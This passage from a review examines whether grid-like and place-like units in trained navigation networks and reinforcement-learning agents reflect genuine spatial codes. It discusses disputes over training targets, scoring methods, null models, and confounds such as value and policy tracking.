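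There was also doubt about whether the units were grid-like. According to Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) found that the hexagonal patterns in DeepMind's network were indistinguishable from blurred noise. The shuffled-field control and the noise control thus led to different conclusions about the same network. If the noise comparison is right, the agent's navigation scores and the silencing result still stand, but they concern a useful spatial layer that only weakly resembles grid cells.

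Because the patterns first appeared during the supervised stage, DeepMind's study does not show that reward alone produces them.

### The dispute over training targets

In the years after DeepMind's study, several groups reported grid-like units in networks trained to track position. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, summarise their version of the result as "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells". (An RNN is a recurrent neural network.) Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete object to the idea that path integration is what produces the cells. Their argument has three premises:

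1. Most networks that learn to path-integrate do so without grid-like units.
2. Grid-like units appear when the training targets have a shape that already favours a lattice.
3. Neither the task nor what is known about place cells gives a reason to choose those targets.

#### How often grid-like units appear

To support the first premise, Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, activation functions, targets and other settings. Most estimated position to within 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide. Few had any units with a grid score above 0.8, although one such unit was enough to count a network as possibly having grid cells.

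The proportion itself means little, because it depends on which settings the researchers included. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before, which should have raised the count. But the experiment does show that networks often path-integrate accurately without any high-scoring units. A cut-off of 0.8 would miss moderately distorted lattices, but the researchers also compared the whole distribution of scores with that of blurred noise, and many networks did no better than the noise.

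#### Why the target's shape matters

Both sides use the same mathematical explanation for the second premise. In these experiments, the network predicts the activity of many simulated place cells, each centred on a different point, rather than coordinates. In the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, training makes wave-like patterns grow in the network's units, and those with more power in the targets grow faster.

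If each target is a simple Gaussian bump, the power is highest for a wave of infinite length, which is a uniform pattern. Nothing periodic is favoured. Subtracting a wider bump gives each target an excited centre and a suppressed surround. In two dimensions, the strength of a wave with wave number $k$ (2π divided by its period) is then proportional to

$$\tilde p(k)=\alpha_E\sigma_E^2\,e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2}-\alpha_I\sigma_I^2\,e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

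where $\alpha_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the height and width of the centre, and $\alpha_I$ and $\sigma_I$ those of the surround. The power is the square of this quantity. When the two terms cancel at $k=0$, the uniform pattern has no power, and the strongest waves all have the same period but can point in any direction. Requiring non-negative activity then favours three of these waves at 60 degrees to each other. Added together, they form a triangular lattice.

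The balance between the centre and the surround is sensitive to their relative heights. If the surround is twice as wide as the centre, the centre must be four times as high for the two to cancel exactly. With equal heights, the uniform pattern has about 100 times the power of the strongest wave on the outer ring. Schaeffer and colleagues found that earlier papers described equal heights, but the code used a "difference of softmaxes", which normalises the centre and the surround so that they nearly cancel. When they trained networks on the targets described in the papers, no lattices appeared.

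The formula also explains the spacing. For balanced targets with a centre width of 12 centimetres and a surround twice as wide, the strongest waves have a period of about 78 centimetres, so the lattice peaks should be about 90 centimetres apart. Doubling the target width doubles the spacing. In the experiments, the spacing did increase with target width, and almost every network had only one module. Because the programmer in effect chose the spacing by setting the target width, the spacing cannot count as a prediction about the brain.

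#### Whether anything justifies the targets

The centre-surround targets did not improve path integration, so any justification for them would have to be biological. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, looked for the required properties in real place cells. The theory requires the population to cover space uniformly, so that the correlation between activity at two positions depends only on the displacement between them. In 320 recording sessions, the correlations departed from this pattern significantly more than those of simulated targets did. Published recordings of the voltage inside place cells also showed no suppressed surround.

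The first of these tests is less decisive than its tiny p-values suggest, because real cells were almost certain to differ from an idealised population in which every field has the same size. The test also does not show how large a difference would prevent a lattice. The 2022 training experiments address that question more directly. When the targets had several fields each and a range of widths, as real place cells do, the networks tracked position just as accurately but had no grid-like units.

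#### The reply and the answer to it

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that these results agree with their theory, which they argue correctly predicts when hexagonal grid cells appear. The theory requires a particular spectrum, so a network that does not develop grid cells with Gaussian or badly balanced targets does not contradict it.

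That is a good defence of the theory, but accepting it means giving up much of the second premise. If the spectrum of the targets determines whether a lattice appears, path integration alone is not enough to produce one.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues then tested the theory's predictions in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) and reported three mismatches. First, networks developed lattices only occasionally, even when centre-surround targets had the right spectrum. In the earlier sweep, one run out of 1,086 had beaten the standard targets, at a height ratio of 3.57, and two runs with the same settings but different random seeds had scored poorly. Second, networks with non-negative activity produced square lattices alongside hexagonal ones, although non-negativity should favour hexagonal lattices under the theory. Third, lattices could disappear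 when the target width changed within a range of 8 to 20 centimetres. By Schaeffer and colleagues' account, the reply had called the result robust on the basis of widths from 11 to 13 centimetres.

The two groups also disagreed about Gaussian targets, the kind DeepMind had used. Sorscher and colleagues released code that produced square lattices from them. The critics found that these lattices depended on heavy dropout, a high learning rate and the choice of optimiser. With little or no dropout the lattices vanished, but the network tracked its position as well as before. When the critics varied the Gaussian width from 5 to 50 centimetres, networks with non-negative activity had lower grid scores than blurred noise at almost every level of blur.

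#### Where this leaves the argument

The evidence strongly supports the claim that learning to path-integrate does not by itself produce grid-like units, but path integration may still matter. The 2026 review points out that centre-surround targets alone produce lattices in two orientations, 30 degrees apart, whereas real grid cells in a module share an orientation. Networks that also have to path-integrate produce aligned lattices. The review does not treat sensitivity to settings as a fatal problem, because the brain could have the right settings. It considers the unrealistic targets more serious.

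The network in the co-emergence model predicts only sensory input, so periodic units can emerge without designed centre-surround targets. But the strict count fell almost to zero when the researchers removed the constraint on excitatory and inhibitory connections, so the model also depends on factors other than the task. Theorists are still working out which factors matter. Kunin, Kymn and colleagues (2026), in *A group theoretic perspective on path integration*, found that hidden units in their networks abruptly specialise in individual spatial waves and form separate modules.

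A researcher who finds grid-like units in an agent should retrain it with different targets, regularisation and seeds before attributing the units to the task.

### When a study finds no grid-like units

Agents trained on reward alone have no designed place-cell targets, so they would be a cleaner test of whether navigation produces a periodic code. Finding no grid-like units in such an agent is informative only if the study could have detected them.

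Neither of the scores in Liu and Borisyuk's water-maze study detects periodic activity, so low scores don't rule out periodic units in their agents.

A negative result is stronger evidence against grid-like units when the study's method is less likely to miss them. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent has such units. A negative result lowers that chance only to 19% if the method would miss them 95% of the time, but to about 2% if it would miss them 10% of the time.

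Researchers can measure the miss rate by scoring simulated units that have a known lattice pattern. They take the path the agent followed, simulate a unit whose activity along it is a triangular lattice plus noise, and map, smooth and score that unit in the same way as the real ones. Repeating this with different spacings, orientations and noise levels shows which lattices the method can detect. In the water maze, the heavy smoothing of the maps could blur out the lattice. An agent that swims straight to the platform may also never visit enough of the arena to reveal six neighbouring peaks.

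Each layer of the water-maze network has only 16 units, so finding no grid-like units in one layer is reasonable evidence against a common type of unit but almost none against a rare one. If 2.8% of units were grid-like, as in the co-emergence model at its stricter cut-off, a layer of 16 would contain none about 63% of the time, assuming that units are independent. If the share were 25%, as DeepMind reported, this would happen only 1% of the time.

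## Do higher scores go with better navigation?

If place-like and heading-like units help an agent navigate, agents with higher scores should tend to reach the goal faster. In the water maze, Liu and Borisyuk found that both of their scores were higher in agents that more often swam straight to the platform. This pattern is weak evidence that the units improve navigation, because the auxiliary tasks, the routes and the formulas can each produce it.

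### What the auxiliary tasks changed

Liu and Borisyuk trained ten agents in each of 13 conditions, 130 agents in all. The conditions were a baseline with no auxiliary task and 12 auxiliary tasks, counting the north, east and combined versions of the heading tasks separately. They examined each agent at eight checkpoints, after roughly 0, 100,000, 200,000, 300,000, 500,000, 1 million, 1.5 million and 2.5 million time steps. At each checkpoint they classified the agent's strategy in 100 episodes, using the same random starting conditions every time. They made the maps from the separate set of 216 episodes.

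They measured performance by episode length. All the categorical tasks slowed early learning but led to shorter episodes late in training, though this benefit was less clear for the left-right turn to east. Most numerical tasks made no significant difference; the exception, angle distance to east, helped throughout training. The explore bonus sped up early learning but did not significantly improve the final policy.

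| Auxiliary task | Late performance compared with baseline | Spatial representation score | Direction representation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical tasks | Better | Higher, most of all for quadrant position | Higher, especially for faced wall and left-right turn |
| Angle distance to east | Better | Highest of the numerical tasks | Highest of the numerical tasks |
| Other numerical tasks | No significant change | Slightly higher | Higher |
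| Reward tasks | No significant change | No effect described | No improvement |

The first two rows fit the idea that better scores bring better navigation, but the third does not, because goal distance and terminal prediction raised the average direction score without a significant gain in performance. A higher direction score therefore does not guarantee a noticeable improvement in navigation, though a comparison with ten agents per condition could easily miss a small one.

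Terminal prediction raised the direction score, even though it was the only supervised task on which the agents' errors did not fall steadily. The agents were not clearly learning to predict the end of the episode, so there is little reason to expect the task to improve their heading units. One possible explanation is that the score, as printed, grows with the size of a unit's activity. Every numerical and categorical task adds an output to the actor branch, and training that output could enlarge the activity of the units that feed it. The only tasks that did not raise the score were the two reward tasks, which add no output. Dividing each heading map by the typical size of the unit's activity would show whether the tuning itself had changed.

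The auxiliary tasks also changed the agents' behavior. Near the end of training, baseline agents still relied on circling, while agents with categorical tasks had almost stopped. Most groups with categorical tasks rarely circled even early in training, when more of their agents were stuck instead.

### The correlation with direct navigation

For each score, Liu and Borisyuk plotted each agent's average against the share of its episodes classified as direct. They reported an R² on each plot, the proportion of the variation in direct navigation that a straight line accounts for. They describe both correlations as positive and the one for heading as apparently stronger, but they did not test the difference.

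According to the captions, these data come from "late in training (2.5e5 time steps)". That must be a misprint for 2.5 million steps, because there was no checkpoint at 250,000, which would also be early in a run of 3 million. The preprint by Liu and Borisyuk has the same error.

Direct navigation is a noisy measure for one agent at one checkpoint. An agent that navigates directly half the time on average would often score anywhere from 45% to 55% over 100 episodes. The image classifier's mistakes add to the noise. Direct navigation in the baseline agents also rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next, so a plot made at 1.5 million steps might look different.

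Noise in a score weakens its correlation with anything else. Suppose a perfect measure of place tuning would correlate at 0.6 with direct navigation, but only half of the variation in the actual score reflects place tuning. The observed correlation would be about 0.42, and R² would fall from 0.36 to 0.18. The spatial representation score can rank smoothed noise above a clean place field, so its weaker correlation may reflect flaws in the score more than how the agents navigate. Liu and Borisyuk similarly note that the difference could depend on how they defined the scores and chose the parameters.

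They also suggest that the difference is to be expected, because the platform was always in the south-east corner and an agent that can reliably head south-east already has most of a good strategy. They expect that representing position might matter more in a task where the agent had to explore within each episode.

The choice of auxiliary tasks may have favoured heading as well. Seven of the 12 tasks trained the network to predict something about heading, and only two to predict something about position. This probably widened the spread of the agents' heading scores, and a wider spread tends to strengthen a correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same.

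### Mixing agents from different conditions

Liu and Borisyuk hypothesise that auxiliary tasks help because they give the network useful units early in training, which make complex strategies easier to learn. If so, among agents trained with the same auxiliary task, those with higher scores should navigate better. A plot that pools agents from different auxiliary-task conditions cannot show this, because an auxiliary task could raise the score and improve navigation independently.

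The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Let $a$ be the share of the variation in scores that lies between conditions rather than within them, and $b$ the same share for direct navigation. With equal numbers of agents in each condition, the pooled correlation is

$$r = r_B\sqrt{ab} + r_W\sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)}$$

where $r_B$ is the correlation between the conditions' averages and $r_W$ is the correlation among agents in the same condition. If half the variation in each measure lies between conditions and $r_B$ is 0.8, the pooled correlation is 0.4 even when $r_W$ is zero. Within any one condition, knowing an agent's score would then be no help in predicting how well it navigates.

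Subtracting each condition's average from its agents' values would remove this effect. Looking at a single condition is less useful because ten agents are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If ten agents showed a fairly strong correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.19 to 0.86. The correlation would have to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the averages of all 13 conditions lowers that threshold to 0.55, but those conditions were not a random sample of possible tasks.

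Auxiliary tasks could plausibly improve navigation by at least one separate route. With batches of 1,600 steps, an early update could be based on few rewards or none, but a supervised task provides an error signal at every step. It might therefore stabilize training much as a larger batch does, and larger batches improved performance without any auxiliary task.

Ten larger networks from the same study could help separate these explanations. Liu and Borisyuk trained them with 64 units per layer and batches of 20,000, and considered their strategies close to optimal. The networks developed strategies in a similar order to the agents with categorical tasks. The study's average scores cover only the agents with batches of 1,600, so they exclude these networks. If the larger networks had low scores, high scores would not be necessary for good navigation. The comparison would need some care because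 the networks differ in width as well as batch size.

Liu and Borisyuk tested one other explanation for why some auxiliary tasks help, which is that they push the network's weights in the same direction as the navigation reward does. They compared the weight changes from each task with those from the reward using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity was close to zero for all the supervised tasks, slightly positive on average for all but terminal prediction, and had no clear relation to how much a task helped. This explanation therefore does not account for the benefit of the categorical tasks. Better units or steadier training could still explain it.

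### Better navigation can raise the scores

The causal arrow may also point the other way, because the agent's routes shape its maps.

Without a correction for occupancy, the direction score would correlate with direct navigation even in a network with no heading tuning. An agent that swims straight to the south-east corner faces between south and east once it has turned towards the goal. If its headings are spread evenly over that quarter turn, the average of the heading arrows has a length of 0.90. An agent that circles the arena faces every direction about equally often, so its average arrow has a length close to zero. A unit with constant activity would therefore get a higher uncorrected score in the direct agent than in the circling one.

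If the code does divide by occupancy, constant units cause no problem, but the agent's routes still affect the scores. An agent that takes direct routes nearly always passes a given place with the same heading, so a unit that responds to a mixture of place, heading and view will have a consistent value there and a cleaner map. In an agent that wanders, the same unit's value would change from visit to visit.

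In their later study of shortcuts, Liu and Borisyuk addressed this by recording one agent's actions and making all the others repeat them, so that every network received the same observations. With this control, the differences between training conditions shrank or disappeared for a score of how well a whole layer separates different routes, and they concluded that better policies had contributed to the higher scores. They also found that controlling the observations can weaken or hide the tuning, so they recommend measuring it during natural behaviour as well. They did not apply this control to the water-maze analysis.

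### Averages over units

Each agent's score in the water maze is an average over 16 units, and different layers can have the same average. For example, the average direction score is 0.1 if four units score 0.4 and the other 12 score zero, or if all 16 score 0.1. In the first case, the agent might need only the four high-scoring units to navigate, so weak tuning in the other 12 would lower its score without affecting its navigation.

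The average also does not depend on which headings the units prefer. A layer in which every unit prefers south-east scores the same as one whose preferred headings cover the whole circle. The first layer might be enough for an agent to find a platform that never moves, but the agent would need something more like the second if the platform changed corners.

### Training heading and position together

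A more direct approach is to raise the scores and see whether navigation improves. Liu and Borisyuk trained ten agents on the faced wall and quadrant position tasks at the same time, because these were among the best tasks for heading and for place. On each score, the combined agents matched the better of the two groups trained on a single task, but they did not exceed the best single-task values on either.

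Late in training, the combined agents had better mean and median performance than agents with either task alone, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.21 against faced wall and p = 0.12 against quadrant position). The combination also seemed to slow early learning further.

These results could reflect a useful improvement or none at all. With ten agents in each group, a t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. Both comparisons also use the same ten combined agents, so if those agents were better than usual by chance, both differences would be overestimated.

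Even a clear improvement would not have shown that the units caused it, because the second task adds training signal as well as changing the units. Liu and Borisyuk propose a cleaner experiment, in which a new agent starts with the early layers of a trained network, kept frozen. The agent would have the units from the beginning and would only have to learn to use them. Comparing frozen layers with high and low scores would test whether the score predicts how useful the units are.

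### Smooth maps and the shortcut

Both water-maze scores changed little after about a million steps, while the agents' strategies kept improving. The shortcut study shows this mismatch between scores and strategies more clearly, because it measures an easy and a hard part of the task in the same agents.

The goal was in the top-right corner, at the end of a corridor along the top of the arena. A pink wall in the middle of the corridor's side was the main landmark. When it was open, the landmark disappeared and the agent could take a shortcut. Liu and Borisyuk trained agents with different probabilities of finding the shortcut open, from 0.1 to 0.8. They tested each agent at 36 checkpoints, in 50 episodes with the shortcut open and 50 with it closed. Because agents started learning at different times, they measured each agent's training from the point when its average episode first fell below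 180 steps.

All the agents soon learned to reach the goal efficiently when the shortcut was closed. Mean local variance, which is lower for smoother maps, fell sharply over the same period and then levelled off. The agents kept getting better at using the shortcut long afterwards. By the end, agents that had trained with a 0.1 probability of an open shortcut took it about half the time, and those with a probability of 0.3 or more took it nearly every time. The curves for mean local variance had a similar shape across these groups. The score therefore tracked basic navigation but not the differences in shortcut use between agents.

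Liu and Borisyuk conclude that spatially consistent activity is necessary for basic navigation but insufficient for advanced strategies. Their data support the claim of insufficiency well, at least when consistency is measured by mean local variance, but don't establish necessity. Consistency and navigation performance both change quickly at the start of training, so they would be correlated even if neither depended on the other. Learning also makes the routes more consistent, which could smooth the maps by itself. Showing necessity would require finding that agents whose maps stayed rough could not learn the closed route.

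The average score can also stay flat while the units change. When the researchers grouped the maps by shape, those with the clearest response to the goal corner were the most common at first but later became less common, while those with a response near the long route's entrance to the corridor became more common. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that an agent that already knows the route may have less use for the exact position of the goal and more for the place where it has to turn.

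### Landmark sensitivity

The shortcut agents also had to detect whether the pink wall was there. Liu and Borisyuk measured how much a unit's activity depends on the wall by making one place map from the closed episodes and another from the open ones, then taking the absolute difference between the two maps. They describe maps with a difference above about 20 as clearly distinct.

They do not give a formula for the score. If it is the Euclidean distance between two standardised 900-point maps, two maps with a correlation of $r$ have a score of $\sqrt{1800(1-r)}$. Unrelated maps would then score about 42, and a score of 20 would correspond to a correlation of 0.78. Standardising the maps separately would also make the score miss uniform changes in activity. If a unit's activity rose by the same amount everywhere whenever the wall was closed, its two standardised maps would be identical and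 its score would be zero, although the unit would be an excellent detector of the landmark.

During training, landmark sensitivity first dipped, while the place maps were becoming smooth, and then rose. The dip was smaller in agents that encountered a closed shortcut more often and so saw the pink wall more. Liu and Borisyuk hypothesise that the networks at first encode location at the expense of other information, and that frequent exposure to the landmark limits the loss.

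Agents that more often encountered the open shortcut learned to use it sooner, and their landmark sensitivity later overtook that of the other agents. Near the end of training, agents that took the shortcut almost every time had an average score above 20, regardless of how often it had been open during training.

The relationship between score and performance depends on when it is measured. Early on, the groups with more exposure to the landmark had higher sensitivity but were slower to learn the shortcut. A researcher who tested only an early checkpoint could have concluded that responding to the landmark hinders navigation, while one who tested only a late checkpoint could have concluded that it helps.

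Liu and Borisyuk interpret the late pattern as a sign that using a landmark strengthens the response to it more than seeing it does. The pattern could also come from differences in the agents' routes. An agent that always takes the long route follows similar paths in open and closed episodes, so its two maps come from similar data. An agent that uses the shortcut in open episodes skips the stretch of corridor between the long entrance and the opening, and approaches the goal from a different direction, so its maps can differ even if no unit responds to the wall. Making the agent repeat the same actions with the wall pink and then white, without letting it through, would isolate the effect of the landmark.

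### Equal performance with different units

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng more strongly challenge the idea that place-like units are necessary. They trained agents on two tasks. In the guidance task, the goal was unmarked and stayed in one place, so the agent had to find it using the coloured walls. In the aiming task, a red cylinder marked the goal, and both moved to a new position every ten trials.

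They also varied the actions. One set let an agent move or turn directly to any of six fixed compass directions. The other only let it move forward or turn 60 degrees left or right. Agents with both sets came to prefer compass actions for guidance and turning actions for aiming. The researchers then trained agents with only one set.

| Task | Compass actions only | Turning actions only |
|---|---|---|
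| Guidance: fixed, unmarked goal | Place-like units | No place-like units |
| Aiming: moving, marked goal | Few place-like units, and far fewer vector units than with turning actions | Mostly vector units |

Here, a vector unit is one that is most active when something is at a particular distance and direction from the agent, such as two steps ahead and to the left.

Neither the task nor the set of actions determined the result alone. The place-like units make sense because the recorded layer came just before the outputs, which estimated the value of each action. If the goal is fixed, the value of going north depends on the agent's position but not its heading. The value of turning left depends on both, so a unit that ignores heading is less useful.

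In guidance, agents with turning actions had no place-like units, but they learned about as fast as agents with compass actions and their final performance was only slightly worse. A learning curve would have barely shown the difference between the two networks.

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng did find a difference in generalisation when they trained agents from 80% of the possible starting positions and tested them from the remaining 20%. Agents with turning actions succeeded less often from the new positions than agents with compass actions, and the gap grew as the arena widened from 2.75 to 5.5 metres. The agents with turning actions had probably memorised sequences of actions for particular views. In the aiming task, agents with compass actions generalised worse. Liu and Borisyuk tested their agents from the same range of starting positions as in training. If place-like units mainly help in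 unfamiliar situations, the correlation between these units and direct navigation in those tests could understate the benefit.

Even so, the generalisation result does not isolate the effect of the units. The two groups of agents differed in their actions as well as in their tuning, and a turning agent needs longer action sequences to cover the same ground. A related experiment kept the actions the same and varied the dropout rate. Raising the rate increased the number of place-like units, up to a rate of 50%. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng take this as support for a link between place-like units and general solutions, but they measured the number of units rather than success from new starting positions.

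The water-maze agents resemble those in one cell of the table, because their goal was fixed and unmarked and they could only turn or move forward. We would therefore expect few of their units to respond to place regardless of heading, which fits the weaker correlation for the spatial score. The comparison is loose because Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's agents had no memory and a 240-degree field of view, about four times as wide as that of the water-maze agents.

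### Comparisons from 2025

More recent studies have mostly compared different kinds of network. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) looked for combinations of units whose activity rose and fell with features of the agent's path, and found many separate combinations with strong correlations in a trained agent. In a random network, only the first few combinations had strong correlations, and the rest dropped off rapidly. This is good evidence that the alignment between unit activity and path comes from training. It does not show that better-aligned agents navigate better, because an untrained network differs from a trained one in almost every respect.

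Two other studies compare architectures. Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampus facilitates reinforcement learning under partial observability*, report that agents with a recurrent memory learned their navigation tasks in line with animal behaviour, while purely feedforward agents did not. The recurrent agents in their T-maze work also had more spatial information per unit. Memory could explain both results, because it helps an agent choose the right action and also lets a unit distinguish places that look alike. Lin and colleagues found place fields in the agent with a fixed chain of memory units, but no such localised tuning in a comparison agent with an LSTM, a standard recurrent memory. The chain shapes the maps directly, so the difference is better evidence about the architecture than about what an agent needs to navigate.

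A better test would be to train many agents that differ only in their random seeds and score them all on the same prescribed routes. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 29 agents, and detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. The water-maze study trained more agents than that, but spread them over 13 conditions.

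## Other reasons a unit can score highly

A place-like map shows only that a unit's activity varies with position. Researchers often take this as a sign that the network has learned to represent location, but it can happen for other reasons. Nearby places look alike, so even a network with random weights can have smooth maps. A unit that tracks how soon the reward will come can also have a place-like map, with its field at the goal.

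### Spatial units in networks built to recognise objects

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for spatial units in networks designed to recognise objects in photographs. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which apply small filters across an image, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides the image into patches and combines information from them. They tested each network after training on object recognition and also with random weights. None of the networks had a memory, received movement signals or had been trained to navigate.

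The images came from a virtual laboratory. A camera took 6,936 pictures within a small square area of the room, facing 24 directions at each of 289 positions on a 17-by-17 grid. Because the camera faced every direction at every position, a response to heading cannot be mistaken for a response to position, or vice versa.

Luo and colleagues took their criteria from earlier work on animals and networks:

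- A place-like unit has a field that covers at least 10 points of the map (3.5% of the area) and at most half of it.
- They measured heading tuning by the mean resultant length over the 24 directions. The paper gives no cut-off.
- A border-like unit has a border score above 0.5 for at least one wall. The score compares average activity within three map points of that wall with average activity in the middle of the area.

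Many units passed, including units in the networks with random weights. Most had mixed tuning, and a large share responded to both place and heading. The paper shows the proportions in pie charts and gives no percentages in the text, so it is hard to tell how much training changed them.

The researchers then trained linear decoders to read position, heading and distance to the nearest wall from a layer's activity. After training on 30% of the positions (about 87), the decoders predicted all three at new positions far better than guesses that ignored the image. One such guess, always choosing the centre of the area, would miss the true position by about 40% of the area's width on average. Decoding from the random VGG-16 was less accurate than from the trained one, but still much better than guessing.

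Luo and colleagues ranked the units by each spatial criterion, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained new decoders on the rest. Accuracy hardly changed even when they removed a large proportion of the units, and removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoder reduced accuracy more, though some decoding was still possible.

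This is a lenient test of whether the spatial units matter, because each new decoder could use the remaining units. VGG-16's last hidden layer has 4,096 units, so removing 90% would still leave about 400 from which to predict two coordinates. Many of these would also have some spatial tuning, though less than the units at the top of the ranking.

### What the reviewers disputed

The journal *eLife* published the paper unrevised, with three reviews and a provisional reply. Its editors called the findings important but the evidence for the conclusion incomplete.

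Several objections concern the claim about brains. One reviewer pointed out that rodents' spatial cells keep working in the dark, where a network that depends on images would have nothing to respond to. The reviewer also suspected that the virtual area's walls had unusually distinctive features. Another reviewer asked about grid cells, which the study did not examine. These objections matter less for artificial agents, where the question is whether a standard score can distinguish a network that has learned about space from one that hasn't.

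A reviewer also argued that training a decoder on positions in effect turns the network into a spatial one. Luo and colleagues replied that linear decoders are standard practice and that decoding worked on untrained networks too. The objection does not affect the unit counts, because the network's weights were fixed and the criteria for counting units did not use the decoder.

The third reviewer's criticisms are more serious. Only a small minority of units responded to place regardless of heading. The heading-like examples varied a lot from place to place, and the border-like examples seemed to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle. This suggests that the units respond to views. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng require a unit's field to stay in the same place whichever way the agent faces, and a stricter criterion like this would exclude many of these units.

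The reviewer added that having a null model is not enough, and that researchers also have to show that the real data are no better than the null model. The same applies to agents. If 20% of units are place-like in a random network and 60% are in a trained agent, the random network accounts for only part of the result.

In their reply, Luo and colleagues said they meant the networks as null models, not models of the brain. They planned to blur the images to match rodent vision, vary the room, and test how the units respond to a changed environment. The networks are convincing null models because their units can meet common spatial criteria without any spatial training. But the study does not establish that such units are unnecessary for navigation, because none of the networks navigated.

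### Why random weights can give smooth maps

A small step usually changes the view only slightly, and a network layer turns similar inputs into similar outputs. Let $o(x)$ be the observation at position $x$ with the heading held fixed, and let a unit compute $a(x)=f(w\cdot o(x)+b)$, where $w$ is its set of weights and $b$ a constant. Then for two positions $x$ and $x'$,

$$|a(x)-a(x')| \le L\,\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert o(x)-o(x')\rVert$$

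where $L$ is the steepest slope of the function $f$. The limit applies to random weights as much as to trained ones. A map can still change sharply where the view does, for example where a poster comes into sight.

The water maze is simple enough that we can calculate how an untrained unit might respond across the arena. Suppose a unit adds up the 12 wall distances with arbitrary weights, and the recording covers every heading equally at each position. Each sight line then sweeps the whole circle, so its average reading is the average distance from that position to the walls, whatever the line's angle to the agent's head. In the 300-by-300 arena, this average is 168 in the centre, 115 at the middle of a wall and 84 in a corner.

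Every unit of this kind therefore has a map shaped like a smooth dome with its peak in the centre, or an inverted dome if the unit's weights sum to a negative number. Apart from this inversion, the maps differ only in scale. The dome could be mistaken for the map of a place-like unit, and the inverted dome for that of a border-like one. The dome's mean local variance is roughly 0.3, about the same as that of the smoothed place field scored earlier and better than that of smoothed noise.

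Heading tuning can arise just as easily. Suppose the poster is small and in the middle of the north wall, and a unit is active only when one particular sight line hits the poster. If the recording covers all positions equally, the unit has a mean resultant length of about 0.83, because the line can hit the poster only when it points roughly north. The unit's place map also peaks next to the poster, because the poster fills more of the view from there.

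Real untrained units would combine all 24 inputs, add a memory and pass the result through nonlinear functions, so their maps would be more varied. But the calculation shows that part of a high score can come from the shape of the arena and the agent's view of it.

Learning can also produce spatial units without any navigation task. Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, trained a model on images from a simulated animal, with no reward or correct answers. The model learned outputs that changed as slowly as possible, and a further step limited how many units were active at once. Whether the units became place cells, head-direction cells or cells that respond to a particular view depended only on how the animal moved. For example, when an animal turns often but travels slowly, its position changes more slowly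 than its heading, which favors place cells. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* cites recurrent networks that developed place-like activity when trained only to reproduce their sensory input.

These models learn something related to location, so their place-like units aren't spurious. But the models show that such units can form without learning to reach a goal.

### A unit that tracks expected reward

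An actor-critic agent has to estimate value, the return it expects. If the only reward is at the goal, value rises smoothly as the agent gets closer, and so does the activity of a unit that tracks value.

In the water maze, with a discount factor of 0.99 and ignoring the time spent turning, the value falls from about 1 beside the platform to about two thirds in the opposite corner. Subtracting the average leaves a map with one broad region of high activity in the south-east, which looks like the map of a place-like unit. The activity of a unit with this map can indicate how far the agent is from the platform but not where the agent is, because it is almost identical in the north-east and south-west corners, which are equally far from the platform.

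The recurrent layer of Liu and Borisyuk's shortcut agents feeds the critic, so it should carry information about value. They interpret the units most active in the goal corner as probably forming a place field for the goal, but these units could equally track value. Activity just below the corridor wall, beneath the goal, could distinguish the two, because the agent there is close to the goal in a straight line but has a long way to travel. A unit that responds to straight-line distance from the goal should be active on both sides of the wall, whereas a unit that tracks value should be much less active below it. The maps would have to be only lightly smoothed to show this difference.

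Opening the shortcut also shortens the route from much of the arena, which raises the value there. A value unit's map could therefore change between open and closed episodes, giving the unit a high landmark sensitivity score even if it doesn't respond specifically to the pink wall.

In the water-maze study, Liu and Borisyuk recorded a layer in the actor branch, which does not feed the critic, but two auxiliary tasks trained that branch on quantities closely related to value. Goal distance is highest where value is lowest, and in terminal prediction the agent predicts the number of steps left, which determines the value. Of the two example maps they single out for a clear local preference, one came from an agent with the goal distance task and the other from an agent with the quadrant position task, so both agents had learned to predict something about position directly.

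Units in the actor branch may also track the agent's next action. If an agent circles the arena and turns mainly at the corners, a unit that promotes turning will be most active in those four evenly spaced places. The water-maze map that Liu and Borisyuk offer as an example of possible spatial periodicity came from an agent that mostly circled, so the pattern could reflect the agent's repeated movements rather than a periodic code for position.

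### Testing for value and policy

In *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* (2022), Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues tested whether spatial units track value or policy. They trained mice to use a joystick to move an object across a 10-by-10-centimetre arena into a central reward zone, and trained actor-critic agents on a simulated version of the same task. Some units in the agents and some brain cells in the mice had place fields for the object's position.

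A unit counted as a value unit if its place map correlated with a map of the value at each position. It counted as a policy unit if its preferred directions correlated with the directions the agent chose at the positions where the unit was most active. In both cases, the correlation had to be higher than expected by chance.

They did this for 1,620 versions of the agent, averaging four runs of each. The versions differed in the number of layers, whether the actor and critic shared a network, the amount and location of dropout, and several training settings. Agents that performed better had more value units and policy units, and good performance required plenty of both. Better agents also had more spatially coherent maps, so a researcher who had measured only the place maps might have concluded that better agents represent location more clearly.

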